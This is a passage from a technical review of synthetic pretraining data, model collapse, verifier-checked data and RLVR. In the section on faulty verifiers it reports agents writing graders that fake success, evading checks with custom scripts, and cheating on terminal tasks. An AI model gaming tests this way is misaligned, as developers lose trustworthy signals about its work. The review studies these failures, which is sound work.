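One reason is that language models learn poorly from a single wording. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. If every page says that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, the model may struggle to answer who the first woman in space was. Training on the same page twenty times doesn't fix this, but training on a rephrased version that reverses the order might.

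Rewriting can also make badly written or cluttered text useful for training. Niklaus and colleagues took web pages with low ratings for educational quality and had a generator turn them into tutorials. When they replaced half of a high-quality training set with these tutorials, the average benchmark score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. The original low-quality pages scored only 8.83 by themselves and 9.63 when mixed with the tutorials, so the tutorials needed to be combined with high-quality text to work well.

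Format accounts for part of the improvement too. When the same researchers turned pages into tables with a question and answer, the score on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension with questions about short passages, was 18.72 points higher than with DCLM, the best human-written web dataset in their comparison. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the score fell from 9.25 to 7.66. Some of the SQuAD gain therefore comes from practice at that kind of exercise. Such practice is useful for a model meant to answer questions, but the gain doesn't show that the model understands text better in general.

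Finally, the generator may have a skill that the new model lacks. Its worked solutions can teach the new model a method even if the seed contained only the question. This improvement is limited, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on a generator's text quickly approach the generator's level and then gain little more.

For plain rewriting, a stronger generator helps little. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, text from an 8-billion-parameter generator was better than text from a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion generator brought no further improvement and did worse at encyclopedic prose. Niklaus and colleagues found that, for most prompts, results stopped improving above about 1 billion parameters. One exception was a complicated prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting, where a 4-billion model scored 14.58 and a 1-billion model 13.72.

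The variety of a generator's output seems to matter more than how closely it follows instructions. Niklaus and colleagues compared two generators with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, at turning pages into mathematics problems. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, all of Qwen 3's contained both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still did better. The researchers attribute this to "template collapse" in Qwen 3's outputs, 115 of which opened with identical text, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2's fine-tuning had also included rewriting, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

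### How much synthetic text to mix in

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports the largest set of mixing experiments, covering more than 1,000 models. In the main runs, the researchers trained models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on data that was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic, with up to 200 billion tokens per run. The rest of the data was unfiltered text from Common Crawl. They measured loss on held-out English text from about 15 sources, so a low loss meant that a model was good at predicting mostly human writing.

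Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. When one third of the data was rephrased text and the rest was web text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone at the larger data budgets. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds textbooks remained worse.

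In a finer search with smaller models, the best share of encyclopedic rephrasings was about 30%. The best share of questions and answers fell from around 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5%, but it rose with scale. The search tested shares of 20% and 50% but none in between, so the figure of about 30% must be partly an interpolation.

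Niklaus and colleagues arrived at much higher shares. Their training data was usually half synthetic and half original, and they averaged the results of 12 benchmarks. All four of their structured formats did better with original web pages mixed in than without them:

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half original web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
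| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The original pages mainly restored performance on tests of everyday language such as HellaSwag. Every mixture tested, from 10% to 90% synthetic, beat the human-only baseline of 13.8, and those with 60% to 80% synthetic data scored best, at around 16.8.

The disagreement with the Meta team's 30% probably comes more from differences in measurement than from differences in the text. A model lowers its loss on human writing partly by predicting slang, odd layouts and other habits that rewriting removes, whereas its benchmark scores depend mostly on answering questions. A developer who cares about answers would therefore choose a higher synthetic share than one who cares about modelling human prose. The experiments also used different rewritten formats, so their results can't show how much each cause contributed.

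Commercial claims for synthetic data are larger. DatologyAI, the company behind *BeyondWeb*, sells data curation, and Yang and colleagues cite its work as producing synthetic text seven times as effective as real data. Niklaus and colleagues tested two prompts from *BeyondWeb*, one that continues a page and one that summarises it. When the generated text was mixed with the original pages, the prompts scored 13.73 and 13.01. Both beat the original pages alone, which scored 11.82, but neither beat the human dataset DCLM, which scored 13.77. The test used two prompts and a small generator rather than the company's whole pipeline, so it doesn't refute the sevenfold figure. It does show how much such a figure can depend on which human dataset is the baseline.

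### Stretching a limited supply of human text

Developers are especially interested in synthetic data for when they have more computing power than text. Yu and Xiong simulated this by giving models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the human text needed to make the best use of their computing budget, which was 0.8 billion tokens for the smallest model.

The SynPro method alternates between training the new model and training the generator. The new model first learns from the human text and one batch of rewritten text until it stops improving. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the source page, and usefulness to the new model in its current state. Measuring usefulness directly would mean training on every candidate text, so the researchers instead briefly train the model on a reference set and check how far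 its loss on the candidate falls. The generator then writes a new batch, which is added to the earlier ones, and training continues.

The smallest model averaged 46.8% on nine tests when it was trained on the same human text repeatedly until it stopped improving. SynPro raised this to 50.3%, close to the 51.2% the model reached with ample fresh human text. The researchers estimate that matching SynPro would take a single pass through 34.1 billion tokens of fresh text, while matching plain repetition would take 6.6 billion. The 2-billion-parameter model averaged 54.5% with repetition, 58.6% with SynPro and 57.8% with fresh text.

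Surprisingly, rewritten text beat fresh text, which suggests that information from outside the limited human text reached the new models. The generator was built from an existing 1-billion-parameter assistant that had been trained on far more text than the new models were, and the judge that checked reformatted text for faithfulness was trained on labels from Google's Gemini. The pattern of scores also resembles the one in Niklaus and colleagues. The 2-billion-parameter model's largest lead over fresh text was on a test of common-sense questions, but it was behind on HellaSwag. Practice at answering questions may explain part of the result.

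Before reinforcement learning, only 34.8% of sampled reformatted texts were faithful to their source page, compared with 96.1% afterwards. The generator had often given answers that the page didn't support. Without the faithfulness reward, the 400-million-parameter model closed only 39% of the gap between repetition and fresh text, compared with 79% for the full method.

Yang and colleagues test more cleanly whether a corpus can yield more by itself, because their generator learned only from the limited human text, although they used a small outside model to find related documents. In one experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 200 billion tokens. The baseline repeated 10 billion tokens of human text 20 times and averaged 47.7% on a set of question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the average by 2.3 points, which is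 42% of the 5.5-point gain from fresh human text.

In training runs of a trillion tokens, with 50 billion tokens of human text, the generated text produced 48% of the improvement that fresh text did for the 3-billion-parameter model and 58% for the 6-billion-parameter model. The fresh-text run had only 482 billion unique tokens, because the researchers didn't have a trillion. A full trillion might have raised its score and made these percentages a little smaller, although a smaller experiment found almost no difference between 400 billion unique tokens and 200 billion seen twice.

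In the 200-billion-token experiment, 15.1% of the synthetic documents had at least one factual error that automated checking could identify, compared with 1.8% of the real documents. When the 6-billion-parameter model was the generator, the share was 6.5%. Training on these synthetic documents still raised scores on factual question-answering tests.

| Study | Synthetic text | Model parameters and training tokens | Synthetic share favoured |
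|---|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Encyclopedic rephrasing | 200 million to 1 billion; 1–50 billion | About 30% |
| Same | Questions and answers | Same | From 50% towards 30% as scale rises |
| Same | Textbooks | Same | Often below 5%, rising with scale |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Structured rephrasing | 1.2 billion; 21 billion | 60–80% |
| Yu and Xiong | Rephrasing and reformatting of scarce text | 400 million to 2 billion; 13–70 billion | No fixed share; it grows with each batch |
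| Yang and colleagues | New documents based on related ones | 3 billion; 200 billion | 37.5% |
| Same | Same | 3 billion; 1 trillion | 12.5% |
| Same | Same | 6 billion; 1 trillion | 25% |

The effect of model size is unclear. The Meta team found that larger models tolerated high shares of synthetic data slightly less well, while Yang and colleagues used twice as much synthetic text for their larger model as for their smaller one. The larger model also wrote its own synthetic documents, with fewer errors, and this better quality may have justified the higher share.

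### Reasoning that nobody checks

The K2 Team's argument for not checking its mathematical solutions also applies to most of its other synthetic pretraining data, including generated programs that it never ran. *K2-Horizon* treats each token as a label for the text before it. If a 10,000-token solution contains a wrong line of 20 tokens, only 0.2% of the labels are wrong, and discarding the solution would also discard 9,980 tokens of notation, algebra and sensible technique. Strict checking would also remove more of the hard problems than the easy ones, making the collection less varied.

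The argument works best when errors are scattered. If a generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its errors over a dozen wrong answers at 5% each, a new model that matches those frequencies will still assign the right answer the highest probability. But a generator may make the same mistake 60% of the time. The new model will then learn that mistake as the most likely answer, and more text from the same generator won't correct it. The K2 Team had two different models solve its mathematics problems, which gives some protection where their errors differ.

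A wrong step can also affect the tokens after it. If a solution says that 2 + 2 = 5 and later adds 1 to get 6, the second step follows correctly from the first, and by the K2 Team's count only the first is mislabelled. The final answer is still wrong, and training on such a solution teaches the model to continue from an error when it would do better to go back.

As evidence, the team points to its model's strong results on mathematics benchmarks. Those results show that unverified solutions didn't ruin the model, but not that leaving the data unchecked was better than filtering it, because the scores also reflect the rest of the training. The team did favor successful examples somewhat in supervised fine-tuning, where it trained on nearly all its records of agents at work and then repeated the successful ones at the end.

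One of the team's mishaps suggests that a consistent pattern can harm a model more than occasional errors. In every record of one set of coding sessions, the project was in a folder called "/workspace". The records were accurate, but the model learned to look for projects there. On tasks where the project was elsewhere and its location wasn't given, the model needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team later varied the folder names.

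#### Small experiments can pick the wrong mixture

Most of the mixing experiments above used models with at most a few billion parameters, and the K2 Team's planning shows why the ratios that did best in them may not carry over to frontier models. The team compared a web-heavy mixture, with 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction data (requests with answers), an instruction-heavy one, with 23.0% web text and 13.1% instruction data, and a third that put more weight on mathematics. In actual training runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mixture had the highest average score over 13 benchmarks (40.5) and the web-heavy one had the lowest (36.6).

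The team then estimated results for a much larger model, with 31 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. It trained 33 small models per mixture and fitted curves that predict the loss on different kinds of text from the number of parameters and training tokens. It then converted those losses into benchmark scores with a formula fitted on earlier experiments. The estimated order for the larger model was reversed, with the web-heavy mixture scoring 57.4, the mathematics-heavy one 56.7 and the instruction-heavy one 55.1. The team explains that instruction data and mathematics help a small model quickly but the gains soon level off, whereas a larger model can make use of the breadth of the web.

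The team acted on the prediction without training the lower-ranked mixtures at that size. The prediction is far from certain, because the fitted curves were extrapolated about 20 times beyond the largest small model and 340 times beyond the longest small run, and the gap between the best and worst mixtures was only about two points. It also doesn't show that human writing works better, since the "web" category contains a lot of text that models had rephrased.

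### Model collapse

The experiments so far cover one round of generation, or a few rounds with the same human text always present. Another concern is what happens when many successive models each train on text from the one before.

A simple statistical example shows the mechanism. Take 100 random numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with variance σ². Fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means using their average as the centre and their mean squared distance from that average as the variance. The sample's own average always lies at least as close to the sample as the true centre does, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. For n numbers, its expected value is

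(1 − 1/n) · σ²

or 0.99σ² when n is 100. Now draw 100 numbers from the fitted curve, throw the old ones away, and fit again. Each generation multiplies the expected variance by another 0.99, and after 100 generations 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, is left. A typical run does worse, with about 13% left, because a few lucky runs pull up the average. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the expected value but doesn't stop the process, since the variance in most runs still drifts towards zero.

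When each model trains only on text generated by the previous one, rare things disappear from the text first. If a phrase appears in one document per million and the next model trains on a million documents, the chance that none of them contains the phrase is about 37%. If none does, a model that reproduces only what was in its training data can't bring the phrase back in the next generation.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this effect model collapse in work published in 2023 and 2024. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued that even one round of training on synthetic data is enough to do harm. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, they found signs of collapse with as little as 1% synthetic data in a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They expected larger models to reduce the problem but not remove it.

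#### What happens when the old data stays

The usual reply is that developers don't throw the old data away. In the bell-curve example, suppose that each generation adds its 100 numbers to a growing pool, which still contains the original 100, and that the next fit uses the whole pool. The k-th fit then multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(100k²)

These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product never falls below 98.4%. Part of the benefit comes from the larger pool. If each generation instead drew an entirely new sample, as large as the pool, from the previous model, about 95% of the variance would be left after 100 generations, and it would keep falling indefinitely.

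A steady supply of new human data also helps, even if it is small. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each generation are newly drawn from the original distribution and the other 90 from the latest model, the expected variance stops falling at about 95% of its true value. With only one real number in each 100, it stops at about 66%.

The language-model experiments partly fit this picture. When Yu and Xiong trained only on the newest batch of synthetic text instead of adding it to the earlier ones, the share of the gap that SynPro closed fell from 79% to 57%. The Meta team saw no degradation from a single round of rephrased text, which contradicts the claim that any synthetic data does harm. The team thought its poor results with generated textbooks fit the predictions of model collapse, but a single round can't show a decline over generations, and its mixture with one third textbooks eventually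 beat pure web text. Textbook chapters written by a 7-billion-parameter model may have been a poor substitute for web text.

#### Which conditions resemble actual practice

Developers keep old crawls rather than replacing all their data in every generation. Even in K2-Horizon's heavily synthetic pretraining text, about a third is human-written by the strict rule. The generators are also often larger than the model being trained and come from a different company, and each rephrased document starts from a human-written page. With billions of documents, the sampling error in the bell-curve example would be negligible for anything common.

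Some narrowing is still visible after one round. The Meta team found that synthetic text covered a slightly smaller range of words than Common Crawl. Yu and Xiong measured how predictable each text was to a model trained on human writing, and even their faithful rewrites included somewhat fewer surprising texts than the originals. To check for this kind of narrowing, the K2 Team compressed samples of its synthetic text, since repetitive text compresses better, and changed its pipeline until the results nearly matched those for natural text. This test would detect stock phrases much more easily than missing opinions or dialects.

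In practice, chains of models are also getting longer. K2-Horizon was trained on GPT-OSS-120B's rewrites of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, OpenAI trains new models on text from its earlier ones, and newer web crawls contain more chatbot prose. None of the experiments here followed such a chain over many generations at a realistic size. The risk is probably greatest in subjects and languages with little human text. For example, NVIDIA's Indian-language data came mostly from machine translation. If later translation models are trained on text like this, there may be too few original documents to restore what earlier models lost.

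## Data that is checked by a verifier

Model collapse can happen because nothing outside the chain of models corrects their errors. A verifier can provide that correction if it checks a model's attempts with something other than a language model, such as software tests, a proof checker or the rules of a game. The developer then uses the results to train the same model or another one.

### Filtering, rewards and proofs

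The simplest version of this loop is a filter. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, starts with questions that have known answers. A model writes out its reasoning for each question, a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, and the developers fine-tune the model on them. The improved model then tries again. For questions the model keeps failing, the developers also give it the right answer and prompt it for reasoning that leads to it.

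Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of check as a score, so training also uses failed attempts. For the reasoning version of its flagship model, the K2 Team had the model attempt each problem eight times and removed the problems it solved seven or eight times. The team then trained it on the 7,500 hardest remaining problems, with 16 attempts at each. It also had to separate wrong answers from technical failures. If a test machine crashed, the training program discarded every attempt at that problem, because crashes were more common in long attempts and keeping only the surviving attempts would have biased the sample.

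Proof search checks every step instead of only the answer. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write proofs that a computer verifies. A small program at its core accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results. A model proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns a list of what remains to be proved. A search program tries many sequences of steps, and the finished proofs become training data. Vintage Data describes two recent systems that also break problems up. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a large general model divides a theorem into smaller lemmas for a 7-billion-parameter model to prove. Seed-Prover generates 10 to 50 conjectures about a problem at a time and can use the ones it proves to help solve the problem.

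### Self-play without human games

People supplied the problems in most of these examples, but AlphaGo Zero didn't need them to, because each game it played against itself was a new problem. For every move, its neural network suggested candidates and estimated the chance of winning. A search program then explored about 1,600 continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, the system won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later used much the same method for chess, shogi and Go, again with no human games.

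Go suits this method because every game has a winner, so even two random players produce wins to learn from. A language model that started by choosing tokens at random would rarely produce a success. With the 250,000-token vocabulary of the larger K2 models, the chance of producing a particular ten-token program is about 1 in 10⁵⁴. If every attempt fails, the verifier's results don't show which ones were closer. RLVR therefore has to start from a model that already makes plausible attempts, which in practice has learned to do so from human text or from other models' text.

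### How much information the check adds

Let P be the chance that an attempt passes. Keeping only the attempts that pass multiplies the probability of each of them by 1/P and reduces the probability of all others to zero. Measured as the divergence between the new and old distributions, this selection adds

log₂(1/P) bits

An attempt that passes one time in 64 therefore brings 6 bits. This may seem to contradict the rule that a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, but that rule is about the average result, which carries

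P · log₂(1/P) + (1 − P) · log₂(1/(1 − P)) bits

The average information per result reaches one bit when P is ½. At 1/64 it is only 0.12 bits, because nearly all results are predictable failures. The developer has to check 64 attempts on average to get one success, which provides 6 bits. Self-play provides close to one bit per result, because two copies of the same system are evenly matched.

Six bits is very little compared with the information in the solution itself. If a solution has 4,000 tokens and the model's choice of each token carries half a bit on average, the solution contains 2,000 bits, and the verifier accounts for 0.3% of them. The generator produced the notation, the order of the steps, the wording and every candidate method that the verifier checked.

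Software agents also get outside information beyond the verifier's pass-or-fail result. When the K2 flagship was trained on search tasks, about 84% of the tokens in a rollout came from the search tools. These tokens were not in the training loss, but they could affect what the model wrote next, so counting only the pass-or-fail result understates how much information came from outside.

Small gains from selection can compound because each round of training starts from the improved model. If ten rounds each double the probability of a rare solution, that probability rises by a factor of 1,024, which would take a solution from one in 2,000 attempts to about half of them. Small improvements in the accuracy of each step also multiply within a single attempt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the difficulty of long reasoning chains a "Multiplicative Barrier". A model that gets each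 step right 80% of the time completes a 100-step chain about once in five billion attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it about once in 170. Training on shorter problems could raise per-step accuracy by that much and make the long problem solvable for the first time.

The rules of Go and the results of 4.9 million games were enough to take AlphaGo Zero from random play to a superhuman level. Its search applied the rules at every move, and the results contained at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes.

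### Does the training add abilities?

Self-play in Go clearly produced abilities that the system did not start with. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does the same for language models or mainly makes them more likely to use abilities they already had.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected score on that problem is

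1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that training raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%, which makes the model much more useful. But pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% with 128 attempts. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so imitating a stronger model seemed to add something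 the base model lacked.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics test. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, and 23 of them met the same standard. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

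One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs were too short, and they had left open whether more training would change their result. In 2025, NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the starting model had failed on every attempt.

More training on the same problems doesn't seem to help. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks hardly changed, but pass@256 fell by almost five points. They explain that if even one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8 and pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that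 problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied.

The overall decline can therefore hide real gains. Chen and colleagues found that the trained model solved some problems the base model had failed 256 times, although it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Luck may explain some of the gains, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult benchmarks.

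*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses fall on problems the base model rarely solves, because the model can settle on a wrong approach during training before it has sampled a correct one. If the success rate is 1%, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time.

Other recent results show no decline. Bangera and Gupta (*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, 2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints, and both scores rose. They still conclude that training only sharpened existing abilities, partly because the model's internal signals for recognising a reasoning mistake hardly changed. The high starting score at 256 attempts supports their conclusion, but the later rise in that score doesn't show that the model could already solve the extra problems.

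| Study | Model and test | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, on its training problems | 26.1% → 42.5% | Fell (k = 256) |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 billion, two benchmarks, passes 5 to 20 | 37.3% → 37.7% | 75.2% → 70.6% (k = 256) |
| Bangera and Gupta | 1 billion, school mathematics | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (k = 256) |
| *K2-Horizon* | Flagship, office tasks from its training | 73.3% → 89.3% | 90.7% → 98.1% (k = 32) |

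The *K2-Horizon* figures are the only ones from a very large model. The K2 Team concludes that most of the gain came from the model using abilities it already had more reliably on its first attempt, but that it also solved problems it had not solved before. These were training problems, and a model judged the answers. The share of the trained model's attempts that contained an invalid tool call also fell from 32.2% to 0.1% over training, so some of the newly solved problems may only have needed a correctly formatted command.

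The K2 Team's tests on computer-terminal tasks fit the contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation. The model got stuck in a loop of interrupt commands in 12.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 11.6% afterwards. Fine-tuning on other models' demonstrations, which showed how to wait for a slow terminal, reduced this to below 1%. But the reinforcement learning had not included this kind of terminal session, so it had little chance to fix the problem.

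Most of the evidence suggests that RLVR mainly makes models more likely to succeed at what they can already do, though it also adds some abilities, depending on how developers choose the problems. The distinction is partly a matter of definition. If training raises a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the model already had the ability, but nobody could have used it. That increase is about 10 bits of selection, in the terms used earlier. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) provides a stricter test, with 41 problems that none of a set of open models of up to 8 billion parameters solved in 1,024 attempts each. If one of these models solved many of them after training, that would be strong evidence of a new ability, at least for small models.

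### Systems that invent their own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (2025) is an attempt to apply self-play to language models. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The program must run safely and give the same result each time. The system then hides part of this record, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Because the computer has already run the program, the system can check the answers without a human answer key.

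"Zero data" in the paper's subtitle means that people supplied no training tasks. The procedure starts from a pretrained language model, which also generates the first examples. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, that model had already learned a great deal from its training data, including how to program.

Later systems usually start from more than a pretrained model. Seed-Prover's developers generated over 230 million geometry problems in about a week, according to Vintage Data, but derived them from more than 20 years of existing problems. MiniMax built 100,000 programming environments for its M2.1 model with a system that finds suitable issues and code changes on GitHub and makes the easy ones harder. One pipeline in *K2-Horizon* needs only the name of a field, such as flight booking, for a model to design a database, write tools for it, and produce tasks with a program to check each one. The field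 names are a small human contribution, but the model learned what a flight booking involves during its training.

Without human direction, such systems may also generate a narrow range of tasks. The K2 Team had several agents turn scientific questions and papers into tasks in parallel. In materials science, most tasks converged on two subjects, elastic tensors and Debye temperatures, until the team assigned each agent its own subfield.

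### Human choices inside the verifier

A verifier applies standards that somebody chose. For its coding tasks, the K2 Team started from changes that developers had already made to real projects. Each task's verifier had to fail on the original code and pass once the developers' change was applied. A solution therefore counts as correct if it does what those developers' tests require, even if another design would have been better. The team also limited what the model could practise by leaving out changes that only reformatted code or edited documentation, and projects with fewer than six stars on GitHub.

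Proofs checked in Lean also depend on such choices, because people chose Lean's axioms and wrote most of the definitions that the proofs use. A person or a model also has to translate each theorem into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Which theorems to include is another choice. Vintage Data objects that the benchmarks, generated problems and training environments for mathematical models are all built around high-school problems.

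Only some kinds of task can be checked by a verifier. The agents that turned scientific questions into tasks for K2-Horizon rejected anything that needed a proof, an opinion or an answer in prose. The 9,220 tasks they produced came from question-and-answer sites and research papers, so people had posed most of the underlying problems.

Setting the rewards also requires judgement. When K2-Horizon's flagship trained on factual questions that had an answer, it received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for saying that it didn't know. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" if the chance of being right is above 25%. A developer who set the middle reward at 0.5 would get a more cautious model from the same questions and answers.

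### When the verifier is wrong

When the K2 Team first tried to build coding environments, the same agent wrote both the environment and its grader. The agent often wrote a grader that reported success without running real tests. Such a grader could still meet the rule that it fail before the change and pass after it, for instance by checking only whether certain files existed. The team added automatic checks for common tricks, but the agents evaded them with custom scripts. The team then added a second model that read each grader and the record of its run. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the team trained on the 38,000 it rated as high quality.

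Graders can also reject correct work. In some of the K2 science tasks, the reference solution and the grader used the same wrong formula, so the reference passed and correct attempts failed. These shared mistakes were the leading cause of tasks falsely appearing too hard for any agent. The team then required an independent check that substitutes the expected answer into the original problem.

The system around the grader can also be vulnerable. At first, agents had full control of the machine that later graded them, so they could have written the result file themselves. An access token let some agents reach the team's private repositories, where they could find solutions.

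Small error rates matter most on difficult tasks. If a verifier passes every correct attempt and a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of wrong attempts among those it accepts is

(1 − P) · f / (P + (1 − P) · f)

If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong attempts and all correct ones, about 1% of the accepted attempts are wrong when the model succeeds half the time. When the model succeeds once in 64 attempts, 39% are wrong. Training then rewards these wrong attempts too, and they may be easier to repeat than correct solutions. In an audit of the finished K2 flagship, a model judge classified 24 of 500 passing attempts at terminal tasks (4.8%) as cheating. All 24 were on 10 of the 89 tasks.

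### Rubrics and model judges

Many tasks have no test that a program can run, so developers often have a language model judge the attempt, sometimes with a rubric, which is a list of criteria to mark separately. The judge can reject attempts, but it also learned its standards from training data and may share the mistakes of the model that wrote the attempt.

A judge model's own preferences affect its scores less when it can check against a known answer. In K2-Horizon's search training, the judge only compared the submitted answer with a known one. For office work, a judge gave the finished documents a continuous score against criteria for the task. Its scores for qualities such as a report's clarity or a spreadsheet's organisation depend largely on its learned preferences. The reward for tool-use tasks combined a program's check of the final state of a database with a model's assessment of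 other requirements.

Training that developers describe as verifiable can include model judges. The K2 reasoning tasks used fixed rules to check answers to programming, logic and multiple-choice questions, but GPT-OSS-120B judged mathematics and science answers that the rules couldn't verify.

Judging is less reliable without an answer key. The K2 Team asked 11 models to find errors in 200 mathematics preprints, which contained 717 known errors, mostly identified from the authors' later corrections. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of these errors, but it found every known error in only 46% of the papers. On average, the models found half of the errors in formal results and 35% of the exaggerated claims in the surrounding text. A judge like this would remove many bad proofs from a training set but miss a fair number. The test did not penalise false alarms, so it is unclear how many good proofs the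 judge would reject.

### Sorting a dataset

Whether a dataset is generator-grounded or verifier-grounded depends on what the developer would have done with a fluent, well-formatted but wrong attempt. If the developer would have trained on it as usual, the data is generator-grounded. If something other than a model's opinion would have led the developer to discard it or give it a lower reward, the data is verifier-grounded. If only a model's judgement would have led the developer to do so, the dataset belongs in an intermediate class, with a note saying whether the judge had an answer key.

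Running tests while generating data doesn't by itself make the data verifier-checked. The K2 Team generated 2.3 million records of agents working on coding tasks for mid-training. The agents ran tests as they worked, but the team didn't check the final solutions, so the records are generator-grounded. A format check doesn't change the data's class either. In the largest batch of K2 research conversations, 99.3% passed filters for problems such as garbled text, but none of those filters tested whether the statements were true.

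| Data | What decides whether it is kept or rewarded | Class |
|---|---|---|
| K2 mathematics solutions for pretraining | Length and stray markers | Generator-grounded |
| K2 research conversations | Format filters | Generator-grounded |
| K2 science tutoring dialogues | A teacher model with the reference answer ends the dialogue | Intermediate, with answer key |
| K2 search rollouts | A judge compares the answer with a known one | Intermediate, with answer key |
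| K2 office-work rollouts | A judge scores the files against criteria | Intermediate, without answer key |
| STaR reasoning | The final answer matches a known one | Verifier-grounded |
| Rollouts on K2 coding environments | Software tests | Verifier-grounded, if the tests work |
| Lean proofs | The proof checker | Verifier-grounded |
| AlphaGo Zero games | The rules of Go | Verifier-grounded |

An analyst with access to a dataset's graders could check the condition about working tests by submitting bad answers to a sample of the graders. The K2 Team did this with every grader for its science tasks, submitting empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers and requiring each one to score zero. If a dataset's graders pass many of the wrong answers, the data is closer to generator-grounded, whatever its documentation calls it.

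Only the part of an attempt that the verifier checked belongs to this class. In a Lean proof, the verifier checks every formal step, but in STaR it checks only the final answer. An analyst who needs to know whether the reasoning is sound should therefore treat STaR's reasoning as generator-grounded and only its answers as verified.

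## Whether model-generated data still carries human priors

A verifier usually determines only a small part of the text it accepts. The rest comes from the generator, which learned to write from people. On one view, synthetic data is therefore a compressed copy of human text, and a falling human share doesn't change what a new model learns. The model would keep its human prior (the concepts, styles, beliefs and habits of reasoning acquired from human-written text) even if it were trained directly on very little of that text.

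The argument for this view goes as follows:

1. The generator learned what it knows from text that people wrote.
2. Processing a text can't add information about whatever the text describes.
3. The generator's output therefore contains nothing that wasn't already in the human text.

In practice, synthetic data can teach a model something new. It stays human in character in some of its properties but not in others.

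### The data-processing inequality

The claim that processing adds nothing has a theorem behind it. Let W be a fact about the world, X a human text that reports it, and Y a synthetic text made from X. The mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits that X reveals about W on average. If Y depends on W only through X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

This is the data-processing inequality. Suppose W is the result of a coin toss and X is a witness's report, which is right 90% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits about the toss. If a model rewords it a thousand times, all the versions together still carry at most 0.53 bits. If the model reverses one report in ten by mistake, a single version carries only 0.32 bits.

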